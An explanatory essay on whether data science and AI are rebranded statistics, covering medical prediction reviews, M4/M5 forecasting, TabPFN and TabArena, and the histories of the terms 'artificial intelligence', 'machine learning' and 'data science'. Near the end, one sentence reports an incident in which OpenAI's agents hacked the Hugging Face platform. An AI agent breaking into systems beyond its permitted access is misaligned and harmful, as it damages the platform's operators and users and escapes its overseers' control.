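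The reviewers measured the gap as a difference in log(AUC/(1 − AUC)). In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. In the other 137, the average difference was 0.34 in favor of machine learning. If a logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, a difference of 0.34 gives the machine learning model an AUC of 0.81, while the interval for the low-risk comparisons gives it an AUC between 0.71 and 0.78. Much of machine learning's apparent advantage therefore probably came from faulty testing, although the low-risk comparisons don't rule out a small advantage for either method.

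These results are now mainly of historical interest. Of the 26 studies that used neural networks, 22 used a single hidden layer. The reviewers excluded images, signals and datasets with very large numbers of variables. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* that machine learning is clearly better for medical images and text, and limit the dispute to tables of patient records.

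For such tables, several recent reviews again found little difference:

- *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* (2025) pooled 14 studies. The average AUC was 0.75 for logistic regression and 0.76 for the best machine learning models.
- Huang, Bazzazzadehgan and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of machine learning methods versus traditional Cox regression for survival prediction*, pooled seven studies of cancer patients. The statistical method was Cox regression, which David Cox introduced in 1972 for the time until an event such as death. The standardised difference in ranking accuracy was 0.01, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.03.
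- Zhang, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes*, compared the best model of each kind in 48 articles. The median lead for machine learning was 0.01 for premature births and for unusually small babies, and 0.02 for stillbirths. Only the lead for stillbirths was statistically significant, and it came from few studies.

Zhang and colleagues judged every evaluation in the 90 studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias, and found no improvement in the quality of the evidence since 2022. Some researchers used birth weight as a predictor, although it is not known until the baby is born.

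Other reviews favour machine learning. *Predictive performance of machine learning models* (2026), on stroke patients, reports average AUCs of 0.85 for random forests, 0.82 for support vector machines and 0.75 for logistic regression. Results varied widely between studies, and the review warns against generalising from the averages. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* finds 39 studies with comparable figures and reports better results from machine learning for every type of cancer except cervical.

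Comparisons are more reliable when one team runs every method under the same rules. *A large-scale neutral comparison study of survival models on low-dimensional data* (2026) tested 21 models on 34 datasets. Some forests and boosting methods had better average ranks than Cox regression, but none beat it by a statistically significant margin. With only 34 datasets, the test could miss a small real advantage.

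The AUC also does not measure whether the estimated risks are accurate. If a model doubled every patient's estimated risk, its ranking of patients and its AUC would stay the same, but doctors would treat many people unnecessarily. A model has good *calibration* if its estimates match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 20% of the patients with an estimated risk of 20% have it. In the 2019 review, 56 of the 71 studies did not discuss calibration, and none of the 28 obesity studies assessed it.

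### Forecasting

Forecasters have compared methods in public since the 1980s through the M competitions, named after their organiser, Spyros Makridakis. As in the common task framework, entrants forecast values that the organisers hold back. In the M4 competition of 2018, which had 100,000 series, Slawek Smyl of Uber won by combining a neural network with exponential smoothing, a classical method that averages past values, giving recent ones more weight. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than a simple average of the forecasts from three smoothing methods.

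By contrast, a machine learning method won the M5 competition of 2020, in which entrants forecast daily sales at Walmart. The winner, a student, YeonJun In, averaged forecasts from several models built with *gradient-boosted trees*, a method that adds small decision trees one at a time and fits each to the errors left by the earlier trees. Most teams still did worse than the organisers' exponential smoothing benchmark.

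Differences in the data may explain much of the change. Most M4 series were largely unrelated to one another, and classical methods fit each series separately. The Walmart series came from related products and shops and included information on prices and holidays, so a single model could learn from all of them.

Developers have since extended this idea to *time-series foundation models*, large neural networks that they train on many series and then apply to new ones without refitting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives results from the public benchmark GIFT-Eval, on which three such models had lower errors than every statistical or neural baseline listed.

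Public benchmarks may overstate these models' accuracy, because the test data may have been in their training data. In *Foundation or Formula?*, the statisticians Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) cite a survey of 401 datasets used to test 22 such models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data, so the statisticians generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes to test TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026.

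Neither side dominated. In its worst scenario, TimesFM-3 had 1.31 times the error of the best method. Every classical method had a scenario in which its error was at least 2.2 times the best. The largest classical failures came with only two years of monthly data, when the automatic software stopped modelling the seasons. With four or more years of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. (ARIMA models predict a series, or its changes, from recent values and recent forecast errors.)

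This balance partly reflects the choice of processes. In six of the nine, a classical model had the right formula for the average, and the researchers gave the classical methods, but not TimesFM-3, the length of the seasons. On real data, TimesFM-3 performed about as well as the entries that had finished fifth to seventh in 2018 on 1,000 monthly series from M4, and about as well as the classical methods on 101 economic series dating from after its documented training data.

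### Tables of data

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of simulated tables. Given a new table in which some rows have known outcomes, it predicts the missing outcomes in one pass without changing its weights. Hollmann and colleagues reported that it beat all earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. On classification tasks, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest competing methods that had been tuned for four hours.

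Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a benchmark that they intend to keep updating. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51, rejecting the others for reasons such as duplication, unclear licences or the lack of a real prediction task. Running 16 models on them took about 15 years of computing time.

The best method depended on the size of the dataset and how much work went into each model. On the 33 datasets with no more than 10,000 training rows and 500 columns, the second version of TabPFN won by a large margin, but it could not run on the larger ones. Across all 51 datasets, CatBoost, a program for boosted trees, came first after ordinary tuning. When the researchers averaged several tuned versions of each model, neural networks were the strongest on average. Some of the researchers disclosed that they had helped build TabPFN or other competing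 networks.

Erickson and colleagues called the contest between boosted trees and deep learning a "false dichotomy", because combining the two worked much better than using either alone. Smyl's winning entry in M4 also combined two kinds of method.

Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026), in *TabBioMed*, ran a similar test on 94 biomedical datasets. The table gives the average rank (lower is better) of ten of the 21 models in their main comparison. The lasso and the elastic net are closely related to ridge regression. The lasso's penalty can set some weights exactly to zero, and the elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties.

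| Model | Group in TabBioMed | Average place |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | foundation model | 8.0 |
| TabM | neural network | 8.2 |
| CatBoost | tree-based | 9.1 |
| Support vector machine | classical baseline | 10.8 |
| Elastic net | classical baseline | 10.9 |
| Ridge regression | classical baseline | 11.2 |
| Lasso | classical baseline | 11.4 |
| Random forest | tree-based | 11.6 |
| Linear model, not tuned | classical baseline | 15.2 |
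| Single decision tree | tree-based | 18.8 |

The researchers found no statistically significant differences among the ten best models. At least one classical baseline was in the top five on 41 of the 94 datasets. Moving from the untuned linear model to ridge regression gained four places on average, and moving from ridge regression to the best foundation model gained about three. Ridge regression was also far faster, taking a median of 0.003 seconds to make predictions for 1,000 rows, compared with 24 seconds for TabICLv2.

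### How much data flexible methods need

In 2014, Tjeerd van der Ploeg and colleagues studied how many patients different methods need. They artificially enlarged three real sets of medical records and fitted models to samples of various sizes, measured by the number of *events* (patients who had the outcome) per predictor. Logistic regression came close to its best AUC with 20 to 50 events per predictor. Random forests, support vector machines and neural networks were still unstable with more than 200.

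With ten predictors and an outcome that affects 10% of patients, logistic regression would need 2,000 to 5,000 patients by those figures, and the flexible methods more than 20,000. Hu and colleagues cite a later study in which random forests sometimes needed over 20 times as many events per predictor as logistic regression.

The median study in the 2019 review had eight events per predictor, too few even for logistic regression by van der Ploeg's figures. The tie in the medical reviews may therefore reflect small datasets as much as the methods themselves.

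Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, drew a more general contrast in a 2023 blog post, *Bayesian statistics and machine learning*. He associated machine learning with large models, plentiful data and few assumptions except that the test data resemble the training data. He associated Bayesian inference with strong assumptions, which analysts need when data are sparse and they cannot collect more, as in the study of national elections.

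Plant breeding offers some support for this. *Decision-Making with Statistics and Data Science in the Age of AI* (Tanaka, 2026) describes a contest in which 30 teams predicted maize yields for 548 hybrids at 26 sites. Eight of the ten teams that best ordered the hybrids within each site used a *mixed model*, a regression that treats some effects, such as those of individual varieties, as draws from a common distribution. Tanaka argues that ready-made machine learning does poorly on field trials because the trials are small and have many sources of variation. But the contest scored teams by the size of their errors, and the team that ranked tenth for ordering hybrids ranked 25th by that measure.

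Pretrained networks fit the contrast less well. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients with known true risks and compared three such networks with a penalised logistic regression. In 44 of the 48 main scenarios, the newest TabPFN was about as close to the true risks as the regression. It was closer in the other four, which all had only 200 patients and an outcome rate of 3%, or about six events. The network therefore did better than the regression only where the data were scarcest, the opposite of what van der Ploeg's results would suggest.

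A likely reason is that the simulated tables contain the developers' assumptions about what real tables look like, and training builds those assumptions into the network. The assumptions then act as a Bayesian prior, and PFN stands for "prior-data fitted network". TabPFN is therefore close to Gelman's description of Bayesian inference, although people call it machine learning. Gelman himself said that "machine learning" has no precise definition and can include Bayesian inference.

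Defining machine learning as statistics "with a focus on large data volumes" therefore works poorly, because the size of a dataset is a better guide to which method will work than to which field the method belongs to. Zhang and colleagues' review includes machine learning studies with as few as 50 pregnancies, and a logistic regression does not become machine learning when fitted to millions of birth records. The definition could cover TabPFN if its millions of simulated tables counted as large data, but then the size of the dataset that a user wants to analyse, which is what people usually mean by data volume, would no longer matter.

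### Sorting the methods into two groups

The main weakness of all these comparisons as evidence about the two fields is that researchers classify the methods differently. Christodoulou and colleagues counted penalised logistic regression as statistics and "bagged" logistic regression, which averages many regressions fitted to random resamples of the data, as machine learning. Hu and colleagues call a logistic regression statistical if the analyst chooses its settings and predictors in advance. They call it machine learning if the analyst tunes its penalty by cross-validation, which involves repeatedly fitting the model on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. They acknowledge that the two are mathematically similar.

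Forecasters also disagree about whether boosted trees count as statistics or machine learning. The organisers of M5 treated the success of boosted trees as a success for machine learning. But *t₀* (2026), which introduces a time-series foundation model, lists them under "Traditional statistical methods", while noting that they came from machine learning on tabular data.

| Method | Counted as statistical or classical | Counted as machine learning |
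|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a tuned penalty | Christodoulou and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
| Support vector machine | Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues | Christodoulou and colleagues |
| Gradient-boosted trees | *t₀* | Zhang and colleagues |

These choices can affect the result of a comparison. The cancer review that favoured machine learning classed penalised Cox regression as machine learning, so any good result for that method counted against statistics. The 2019 review classed penalised regressions as statistics, so the same result would have counted in favour of statistics under its rule.

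Statistics would do better in these comparisons if methods were classified by their inventors' field. Breiman introduced random forests in 2001, the year he published his essay on the two cultures. Friedman, a professor of statistics at Stanford, published gradient boosting the same year. Tibshirani, who wrote the joking glossary, introduced the lasso in 1996, which both fields now teach. If "statistics" means regression, its best model in the biomedical test was the elastic net, which ranked 14th of 21. Counting gradient boosting as statistics would make its best model CatBoost, which did not differ significantly from the leader.

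But a method's inventors are not a reliable guide to its field either. Breiman drew on work by the computer scientist Tin Kam Ho, and Friedman on a boosting method by the computer scientists Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire. Engineers at Microsoft and the Russian company Yandex wrote LightGBM and CatBoost, two of the most widely used programs for boosted trees.

Even if everyone agreed on how to sort the methods, accuracy would not show which field a method belongs to. A logistic regression and a random forest can have the same AUC but work in completely different ways and rank individual patients differently. In the biomedical test, a single decision tree finished more than ten places behind TabM on average, yet people call both machine learning. If that gap does not put two methods in different fields, neither does the three-place gap between ridge regression and the best pretrained network.

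## How the names were chosen, and how statisticians responded

People who call data science or AI "rebranded statistics" are making the historical claim that somebody gave existing work a more attractive name. The people who chose the names often explained their reasons in proposals, lectures and essays.

### Artificial intelligence

On 31 August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire studying "artificial intelligence". *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It listed seven topics, including language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement and the role of randomness in creativity.

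The proposers wanted to know how to arrange artificial neurons so that they formed concepts, and how to make a computer use language. Their list did not include drawing conclusions from samples, so "artificial intelligence" did not begin as another name for statistics. For years afterwards, many of the field's leading researchers gave little attention to data. In *How Data Happened* (2023), the historian Matthew Jones and the applied mathematician Chris Wiggins call their chapter on this work "Intelligence Without Data".

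John McCarthy, then a young mathematician at Dartmouth, chose the name "artificial intelligence". McCarthy (1987) recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that he and Claude Shannon had earlier collected papers on related subjects for a book. Shannon wanted a modest title that would not seem arrogant, so they called it *Automata Studies*, and McCarthy found many of the papers they received pedestrian. For the summer project he "wanted to nail the flag to the mast". He had told much the same story in a televised debate in 1973, and added that they were trying to get money for the study.

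McCarthy also chose the name "artificial intelligence" with his rival Norbert Wiener in mind. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to the Wikipedia article *Dartmouth workshop*, McCarthy did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

Emily Bender (2026), a linguist at the University of Washington, concludes in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI was a marketing term from the start. She argues that the proposers needed a name that would distance them from Wiener, appeal to a funder and tie together diverse problems.

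McCarthy's recollections support Bender's claims about the money and cybernetics. But he complained that a vague title had brought in the wrong papers, and he wanted the new name to make the goal clear to other researchers. A name can help raise money and still be an honest description of its subject. McCarthy was writing from memory three decades later, and he said that the question needed a historian.

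The name did not bring quick success. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, half of what McCarthy remembered asking for, and the visitors hardly worked together that summer. Only two groups had results from computer programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had one that learned to play checkers. Newell and Simon went on calling their work "complex information processing" for some years, so good research did not depend on the new name. McCarthy thought the name helped later, when he and Marvin Minsky asked for an AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958 and met with enthusiasm instead of a blank stare.

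### Machine learning

Samuel helped establish the name "machine learning" with a 1959 article, "Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers". His program scored a position by adding up features of the board, such as the difference in pieces, each multiplied by a weight. It then looked several moves ahead, compared the resulting score with the first, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. A statistician would recognise a weighted sum whose weights come from data, but Samuel was trying to show that a computer could learn a task from experience, not to offer a new way to analyse data. He hoped such learning would eventually save people much of the detailed programming.

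Researchers who regarded themselves as part of AI popularized the term "machine learning" in the 1980s, according to *Statistics at a Crossroads* (He, Madigan and colleagues, 2019), a report on a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. Many of them were writing programs that learned explicit logical rules. By the 1990s, according to the report, it was clear that the methods and principles of machine learning were closely related to those of statistics, "if not identical", and people from both traditions were contributing to the same problems.

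The name is therefore older than the field's heavy use of statistics. Machine learning researchers already had it when their methods moved towards those of statisticians, so it did not begin as a rebranding of statistics. A statistician can still complain that keeping a separate name after the 1990s hid how much the two fields had in common.

Researchers have also dropped a name when it became a liability. Bender describes the "AI winters", periods when funders lost interest because earlier promises had failed. Researchers kept working on particular problems such as speech and image processing, often without the AI label. Bender's account suggests that the choice between a grand name and a plain one depended partly on what funders wanted to hear.

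### The many inventors of "data science"

In "The Future of Data Analysis" (1962), the statistician John Tukey wrote that he had long thought he was a statistician but had come to feel that his "central interest is in data analysis" (quoted in *A Guide to Teaching Data Science*, 2016). His definition of data analysis included planning how to gather data, interpreting the results, and all of mathematical statistics that applies to data. He considered data analysis a science because its results are ultimately tested by experience and not, as in mathematics, by proof. Tukey did not call the field "data science", but statisticians who adopted that name often treat his article as the field's starting point.

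Other people were soon using the phrase itself. Alvarado (2023), in *Data Science from 1963 to 2012*, followed it through official reports, articles, company names and job advertisements:

| Date | Who used the term | What they meant |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | A US Air Force laboratory | Processing signals, pictures and speech by computer, including early work on neural networks |
| 1974 | Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist | A better name for computer science |
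| 1985 | Jeff Wu, a statistician lecturing in China | A better name for statistics |
| 1996 | Chikio Hayashi, a Japanese statistician | A union of statistics and data analysis that begins with the design of the data |
| 2001 | William Cleveland, a statistician at Bell Labs | Statistics with much more computing and work in other fields |
| 2005 | The US National Science Foundation | The work of people who build and manage scientific databases |

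Wu proposed rebranding statistics. In 1985 he told his audience that the Chinese word for statistics literally meant "general computation", and that people associated it with the clerical work of statistical bureaus. He thought "data science" would describe the profession better, and suggested that new terminology might be a shortcut for a country in a hurry to catch up. The published lecture notes laughter after this remark. In a 1997 lecture at the University of Michigan, "Statistics = Data Science?", he repeated the idea and proposed that statisticians call themselves data scientists. Wu (2022) gives the same reason in *Data science in the age of uncertainties*, that people connected "statistics" with descriptive figures, while statisticians collected data, modelled them and solved problems.

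Other statisticians were just as open about wanting a better image. Three months before Wu's Michigan lecture, Jon Kettenring, president of the American Statistical Association, told its members that "statistics is the data science of the 21st century". He wanted the association to make "image reconstruction" a priority and thought this might require professional help. In 1999, James Higgins reported a colleague's opinion that departments might be wise to drop the word "statistics" because its connotations were so negative.

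Hayashi wanted to change the work as well as the name. He thought that mathematical statisticians had drifted from reality, and that data analysts handled whatever data they had without asking about its quality or meaning. His colleague Noboru Ohsumi excluded data mining from data science for a similar reason. Data miners started from an existing dataset, but Ohsumi thought the more important questions were which data would explain a phenomenon and how to collect it.

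Cleveland's plan also called for reform. It divided a university department's effort into six parts: 25% for investigations with other disciplines, 20% for models and methods, 20% for theory, 15% for computing with data, 15% for teaching and 5% for evaluating tools. Donoho later remarked that several statistics departments he knew could have fitted everything they did into the 20% for theory. Such a department would have had to replace most of its work to become a data science department on Cleveland's plan. But Cleveland, too, expected little from data mining, because he thought computer scientists knew too little about how to approach data analysis.

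Histories that credit the term "data science" to one person are therefore unreliable. *A First Course in Data Science* (2019) says Wu coined it in 1997 and notes that Cleveland did not cite him. *Harvard Business Review* credited two Silicon Valley managers with coining "data scientist" in 2008, although *New Scientist* had carried advertisements for data scientists since 1992.

Alvarado goes further and argues that the phrase circulated continuously from the 1960s, so later users borrowed it rather than reinvented it. The evidence for this is weaker. Alvarado points out that Cleveland wrote of what "the field of data science" had historically done, as if the field already existed. But Cleveland was using the phrase for an enlarged statistics, so he may have meant the history of statistics. Alvarado works at a school of data science and admits that anyone who defines the field, himself included,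 is also trying to influence it.

### Friedman's warning about data mining

"Data mining" began as an insult and later became the name of a field. Economists had used the term since the 1960s for searching through many models until one looked good. Someone who tests 20 unrelated predictors at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one that appears significant, even if none has any real effect. By the 1990s, computer scientists were proudly using the term for finding patterns in large commercial databases.

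In 1997, Jerome Friedman gave a talk to statisticians called "Data Mining and Statistics: What's the Connection?" He was sceptical about the commercial excitement about data mining, which he compared to a gold rush in which the largest profits came from selling tools to the miners. But his main warning was about statistics, because statisticians had treated computing as a convenient way to apply the tools they already had. If they had made it one of their fundamental tools from the beginning, he said, many other data-related fields, such as pattern recognition, neural networks and machine learning, would not have needed to exist.

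Friedman told statisticians that they could keep defining their field by a set of tools, or follow Tukey and define it by a set of problems, as most fields do. The second option would require large changes in what departments taught. He believed that the new fields had grown up around work that statisticians had neglected, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that newcomers had merely relabelled statistics.

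### A job title at Facebook and LinkedIn

Around 2008, Jeff Hammerbacher at Facebook and DJ Patil at LinkedIn had to decide what to call the people on their data teams. Both later explained their choice in essays that Alvarado quotes. Hammerbacher considered "business analyst", "statistician", "engineer" and "research scientist", but thought none covered the job. On a given day, the same person might write a data-processing program, design a hypothesis test, run a regression, build an algorithm for a product or explain results to colleagues. Patil thought "data analyst" might limit what people could do, and that research scientists usually worked too far from the company's products.

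Hypothesis tests and regressions are statistics, but most of Hammerbacher's essay was about engineering. Facebook's database had stopped working under the load of its data, and his team had to build a new system before anyone could analyse much. He compared the job to that of graduate students who handled data in biology and at the particle physics laboratory CERN, and did not say that he took the title from statisticians. Alvarado thinks he probably picked up the term from scientists.

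The job title "data scientist" spread quickly, and was about 57 times as frequent in Google's collection of digitised books in 2012 as in 2008. In 2009, Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, predicted that statisticians would have the "sexy job" of the next ten years. In 2012, *Harvard Business Review* took up the phrase but applied it to data scientists. A year later, the election forecaster Nate Silver made the best-known version of the rebranding charge at the main American statistics conference. Leek (2013) used it as the title of a report on the meeting, *Data scientist is just a sexed up word for statistician*.

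The documents suggest that the charge is misdirected. Statisticians had proposed "data science" as a new name for their own work more than twenty years before Facebook used the title, and they said openly that they wanted a better image. Facebook and LinkedIn had considered older titles and wanted one for a job that combined analysis with extensive software engineering. Silver's description still applies when an employer gives the title to someone doing ordinary statistical analysis, but it does not fit the job Hammerbacher described.

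### From claiming data science to joining it

The new title's success alarmed statisticians' societies. Marie Davidian, the president of the American Statistical Association, wrote in *Aren't We Data Science?* (Amstat News, 2013) that she had discovered by chance that organisations in North Carolina, including her own university, had founded a National Consortium for Data Science. None of its 17 listed representatives was a statistician, and only two of the about 80 people at its leadership meeting belonged to an organisation with "statistics" in its name. Members had also told her of university administrators who thought that statistics was relevant only to small data.

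Davidian concluded, "We aren't data science, but we have a critical role to play," although the column's title sounds like a claim to ownership. Randy Bartlett, a statistician in business, objected in the comments that he and his colleagues were already data scientists. He accused computer scientists of trying to annex machine learning and did not want the association to hand it over.

Bin Yu, then president of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, took Bartlett's side in *Let us own data science* (2014). She listed five parts of data science: statistics, subject knowledge, computing, teamwork and communication. She found them in the lives of earlier statisticians. Harry Carver, for example, worked on air navigation in the 1940s, which required calculations fast enough to use in flight, and Yu suggested he could be viewed as an early "machine learner". Herman Hollerith invented a punched-card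 machine for the 1890 US census, and his company later became part of IBM.

These examples show that some statisticians had always done broad, practical work with computers. They are weaker evidence that the work belongs to statistics, since a historian of computing could just as easily claim Hollerith for computing.

Yu's argument for the name was more practical. She imagined an 18-year-old who looks up "statistics" online and finds census figures and a dull definition, then looks up "data science" and finds something exciting. She observed that computer scientists had invented a new name for each new development, while statisticians had used one old word for everything. Master's programmes in data science were attracting far more applicants than programmes in statistics. If Yu was right, adopting the name would bring in students and money, whether or not it described anything new.

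Terry Speed, another eminent statistician, disagreed. In *Trilobites and Us*, published in Amstat News, he pointed out that student numbers were rising around the world and that demand for statisticians far exceeded supply, and asked why the profession should need to rename itself. In a 2017 presidential address to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, Wellner quoted Speed's advice, "Let's not lose our nerve", alongside Davidian's view that the new names were here to stay and that fighting them wasted energy.

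The American Statistical Association's official position was closer to Davidian's than to Yu's. *ASA Statement on the Role of Statistics in Data Science* (Van Dyk, Fuentes et al., 2015) said there was no consensus on what data science was. It named three communities as the foundations of data science: database management, statistics and machine learning (counted as one community), and distributed and parallel computing. *The Role of Statistics in Data Science* (Wasserstein, 2015) quotes the association's president as acknowledging that data science "encompasses more than statistics". In 2023, the association issued another statement, which also covered artificial intelligence and again presented statistics as a foundation.

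Leading statisticians were more anxious than these statements suggest. Xuming He and colleagues, reporting on a 2018 workshop of about 48 researchers and teachers, warned that statisticians would either flourish "by embracing and leading Data Science" or decline and become irrelevant. They thought most academic staff were "ill-prepared to lead the way", and that departments should judge research by its effect on practice instead of by the number of papers. The organisers deliberately included provocative statements, so the report is better evidence of what worried statisticians than of how close the field was to decline. It was also partly an appeal to university administrators and funding agencies for resources.

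He and colleagues wanted statisticians to lead data science, and wrote in their report that data science, machine learning and statistics share "essentially the same goals." But they did not claim all of artificial intelligence for statisticians, because statisticians do not aim to imitate people or build autonomous learning systems.

### Asking what remains

*"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) records a town hall at the main American statistics conference in 2024. Xihong Lin, a biostatistician at Harvard, recalled that when ChatGPT appeared, she thought it must be overfitting because it had so many parameters. She said people often agree that statisticians can help make AI trustworthy by accounting for uncertainty, but that it was not clear how, since nobody wants a confidence interval for each of a trillion weights that have no clear meaning.

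A more definite answer came from Lin's own field, where researchers predict people's risk of disease from their genes. Of the underlying studies, 86% had been done on people of European descent. The predictions were about half as accurate for Asian populations as for Europeans, and about a quarter as accurate for African populations. A larger sample of Europeans would not fix this, and statisticians have long experience with such problems.

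The panelists disagreed about how much of their old identity statisticians should keep. Abel Rodriguez wanted statisticians to remember what distinguished them, especially their attention to uncertainty and data collection. Eric Xing, who holds posts at an AI university and in a school of computer science, wanted them to "let go of a fixed identity" and work on whatever problems mattered. He argued that language models had succeeded without much of what statisticians value, and that a procedure that works reliably can count as knowledge even without a theory. As an example, he said that someone who has safely poured a glass of water 100 times does not need to present the equations of fluid dynamics.

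Dan Nettleton defined statistics as "the science of learning from data", which is as broad as Broman's definition. Unusually, he concluded that because doctoral students have limited time, the knowledge required of every statistician may have to shrink for the profession as a whole to know more. He compared statisticians to the trees in a random forest, which predicts well because its trees differ. His comparison is awkward for anyone who wants to claim new areas for statistics, because any two statisticians would need to have less in common as the field expanded.

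In *Statistical Leadership of What?* (2026), Anders Gorst-Rasmussen, a statistician at the drug company Novo Nordisk, proposed that statisticians are people who are mainly concerned with whether the data justify a claim and who answer for that judgement, while data scientists are mainly concerned with whether a model works on new data. Like Sosa and Betancourt, he distrusted lists of what machines cannot do, and he gave up on defending the profession by what its members can do.

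An AI system analysing a drug trial might advise readers to interpret one subgroup's result with care. That is good advice if the researchers looked at eleven subgroups and had not chosen them in advance, and the system may well be right to give it. But it will not be there when the regulator asks questions, and a user who dislikes its answer can ask again. In Gorst-Rasmussen's words, a model "can supply an account, but it cannot owe one". A statistician who signs the analysis does owe one, and so has to reconstruct enough of the work to defend it.

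He thought that if the system were right 99% of the time, people would treat it like a calibrated instrument and stop checking each result. Someone would still have to decide which studies were ordinary enough for it, and he counted that decision as statistical work. He also accepted that building systems that reduce the need for statisticians is part of a statistician's job.

Better AI would not refute this argument, because it depends on who bears responsibility, not on who calculates best. But employers and regulators can assign that responsibility to others. Gorst-Rasmussen grants that the role does not belong to statisticians by default, and that many organisations would prefer "a very able calculator that does not complain". His argument is strongest in drug development, where the rules require a named statistician, and weaker for an online shop, where nobody has to justify a recommendation.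 If he is right, statisticians' identity never depended on their methods, so sharing all of those methods with machine learning engineers would not threaten it.

### Jordan's objection to "AI"

Michael Jordan, a Berkeley professor who helped bring statistics and machine learning together, accepts the name "machine learning" but objects to calling the field "AI". He made the case in "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", an essay he posted in 2018 and the *Harvard Data Science Review* published in 2019. It begins with an ultrasound during his wife's pregnancy that showed white spots around the baby's heart. A geneticist said the spots raised the risk of Down syndrome to one in 20. Jordan found that the figure came from a British study done a decade earlier with a lower-resolution machine, and he suspected that the newer machine was showing spots that were only noise.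 The geneticist then remembered that diagnoses had risen when the new machine arrived.

Fixing such a problem requires keeping track of where data came from and whether they still apply, not a machine that thinks like a person. Jordan therefore distinguished imitating human intelligence from "intelligence augmentation", in which computers extend what people can do, as search engines do, and from "intelligent infrastructure", in which networks of devices support transport, medicine or commerce. He thought that calling all three AI drew attention to imitating human intelligence at the expense of the other two aims. In his view, people were creating a new branch of engineering, as earlier generations had created civil and chemical engineering.

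In October 2026, Jordan told the French newspaper *Libération* that events had proved him right. Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, quotes him as saying it had been obvious that the term "AI" "would create the hysteria we're seeing now" about machines that might destroy humanity. When "AI" was no longer enough, he said, people moved on to "artificial general intelligence" and then "superintelligence". But he also blamed companies seeking attention, a Nobel laureate's warnings and journalists who follow one another, so his account doesn't show how much of the hysteria came from the name. When Cerf asked about an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked the platform Hugging Face, Jordan blamed bad engineering. But a break-in by autonomous software would worry people whatever the software was called.

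McCarthy favoured the name "AI" because he thought a field should state its long-term goal. In a 2019 report, He et al. explain why the label returned in the 2010s. The algorithms had changed little since the 1980s, but larger datasets let engineers build systems that imitated human skills in vision, speech and translation, which had been goals of AI since its early decades. He et al. judged the original goal of imitating human intelligence to be "arguably far from being achieved". That judgement is now outdated, because language models use language and solve problems then "reserved for humans", as the Dartmouth proposers hoped machines would.

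Their success also weakens one of Bender's objections. She argues that calling separate, purpose-built systems "AI" creates the illusion of a single flexible learner. That is true of protein-folding and face-matching programs, but a single language model can translate, write software and answer exam questions in law and medicine without separate training for each. "Artificial intelligence" describes such a model fairly well, though it does not suit systems that schedule deliveries or score loan applications, and much of Jordan's complaint is about work of that kind.

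## Particle physics, engineering and the fields that took new names

Physicists and engineers used statistical methods on large datasets for decades before anyone had the job title "data scientist", and they went on calling themselves physicists and engineers. Statisticians cite them to argue that people can analyse enormous quantities of data without a new name for the work, while the other side of the dispute cites them to argue that a field can depend on statistics without belonging to it. But physicists and engineers did sometimes adopt new names, as did several other fields, beginning with biometrics in 1901.

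### Statistics for physicists

Particle physicists study the smallest constituents of matter, mostly by colliding particles and recording what comes out. Quantum mechanics makes the outcome of each collision random, so they have to use probability. In the summer of 1958, Jay Orear of Cornell University lectured on statistics at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. In the preface to the written version, *Notes on Statistics for Physicists* (Orear, 1958), he admitted that he was unfamiliar with the mathematical literature. His main source was the physicist Enrico Fermi, with whom he had discussed the material in Chicago in 1953.

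Orear based the notes on maximum likelihood. One of his examples concerns muons, short-lived relatives of the electron. When a muon decays, it emits an electron at an angle whose cosine, *x*, has the density (1 + α*x*)/2, where α is a constant of nature. Orear asked how many decays an experimenter needs to measure α to within 1% if its true value is −1/3. The standard error after *N* decays is about 1.67/√*N*, so reducing it to 1/300 takes about 252,000 decays. A statistician would choose the size of a survey in much the same way.

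Physicists already had their own words for some statistical concepts, such as "distribution function" for what mathematicians called a "probability density function". Orear warned that physicists' loose use of "probability" would shock a mathematician. In a revised edition, Orear (1982) added that his formula for the error of an estimate "should be at the fingertips of all physicists".

Particle physics developed its statistical methods "without strong links to the statistics community", according to *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, which the physicist Roger Barlow presented at a 2003 conference. Barlow reported that physicists relied heavily on likelihood but did not know Student's *t*, which beginners in statistics learn for small samples whose spread is unknown. Physicists seldom needed it because they usually know how accurate their instruments are. They also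 had little use for the classical designs of agricultural trials, because the effects those designs control were not a problem for them.

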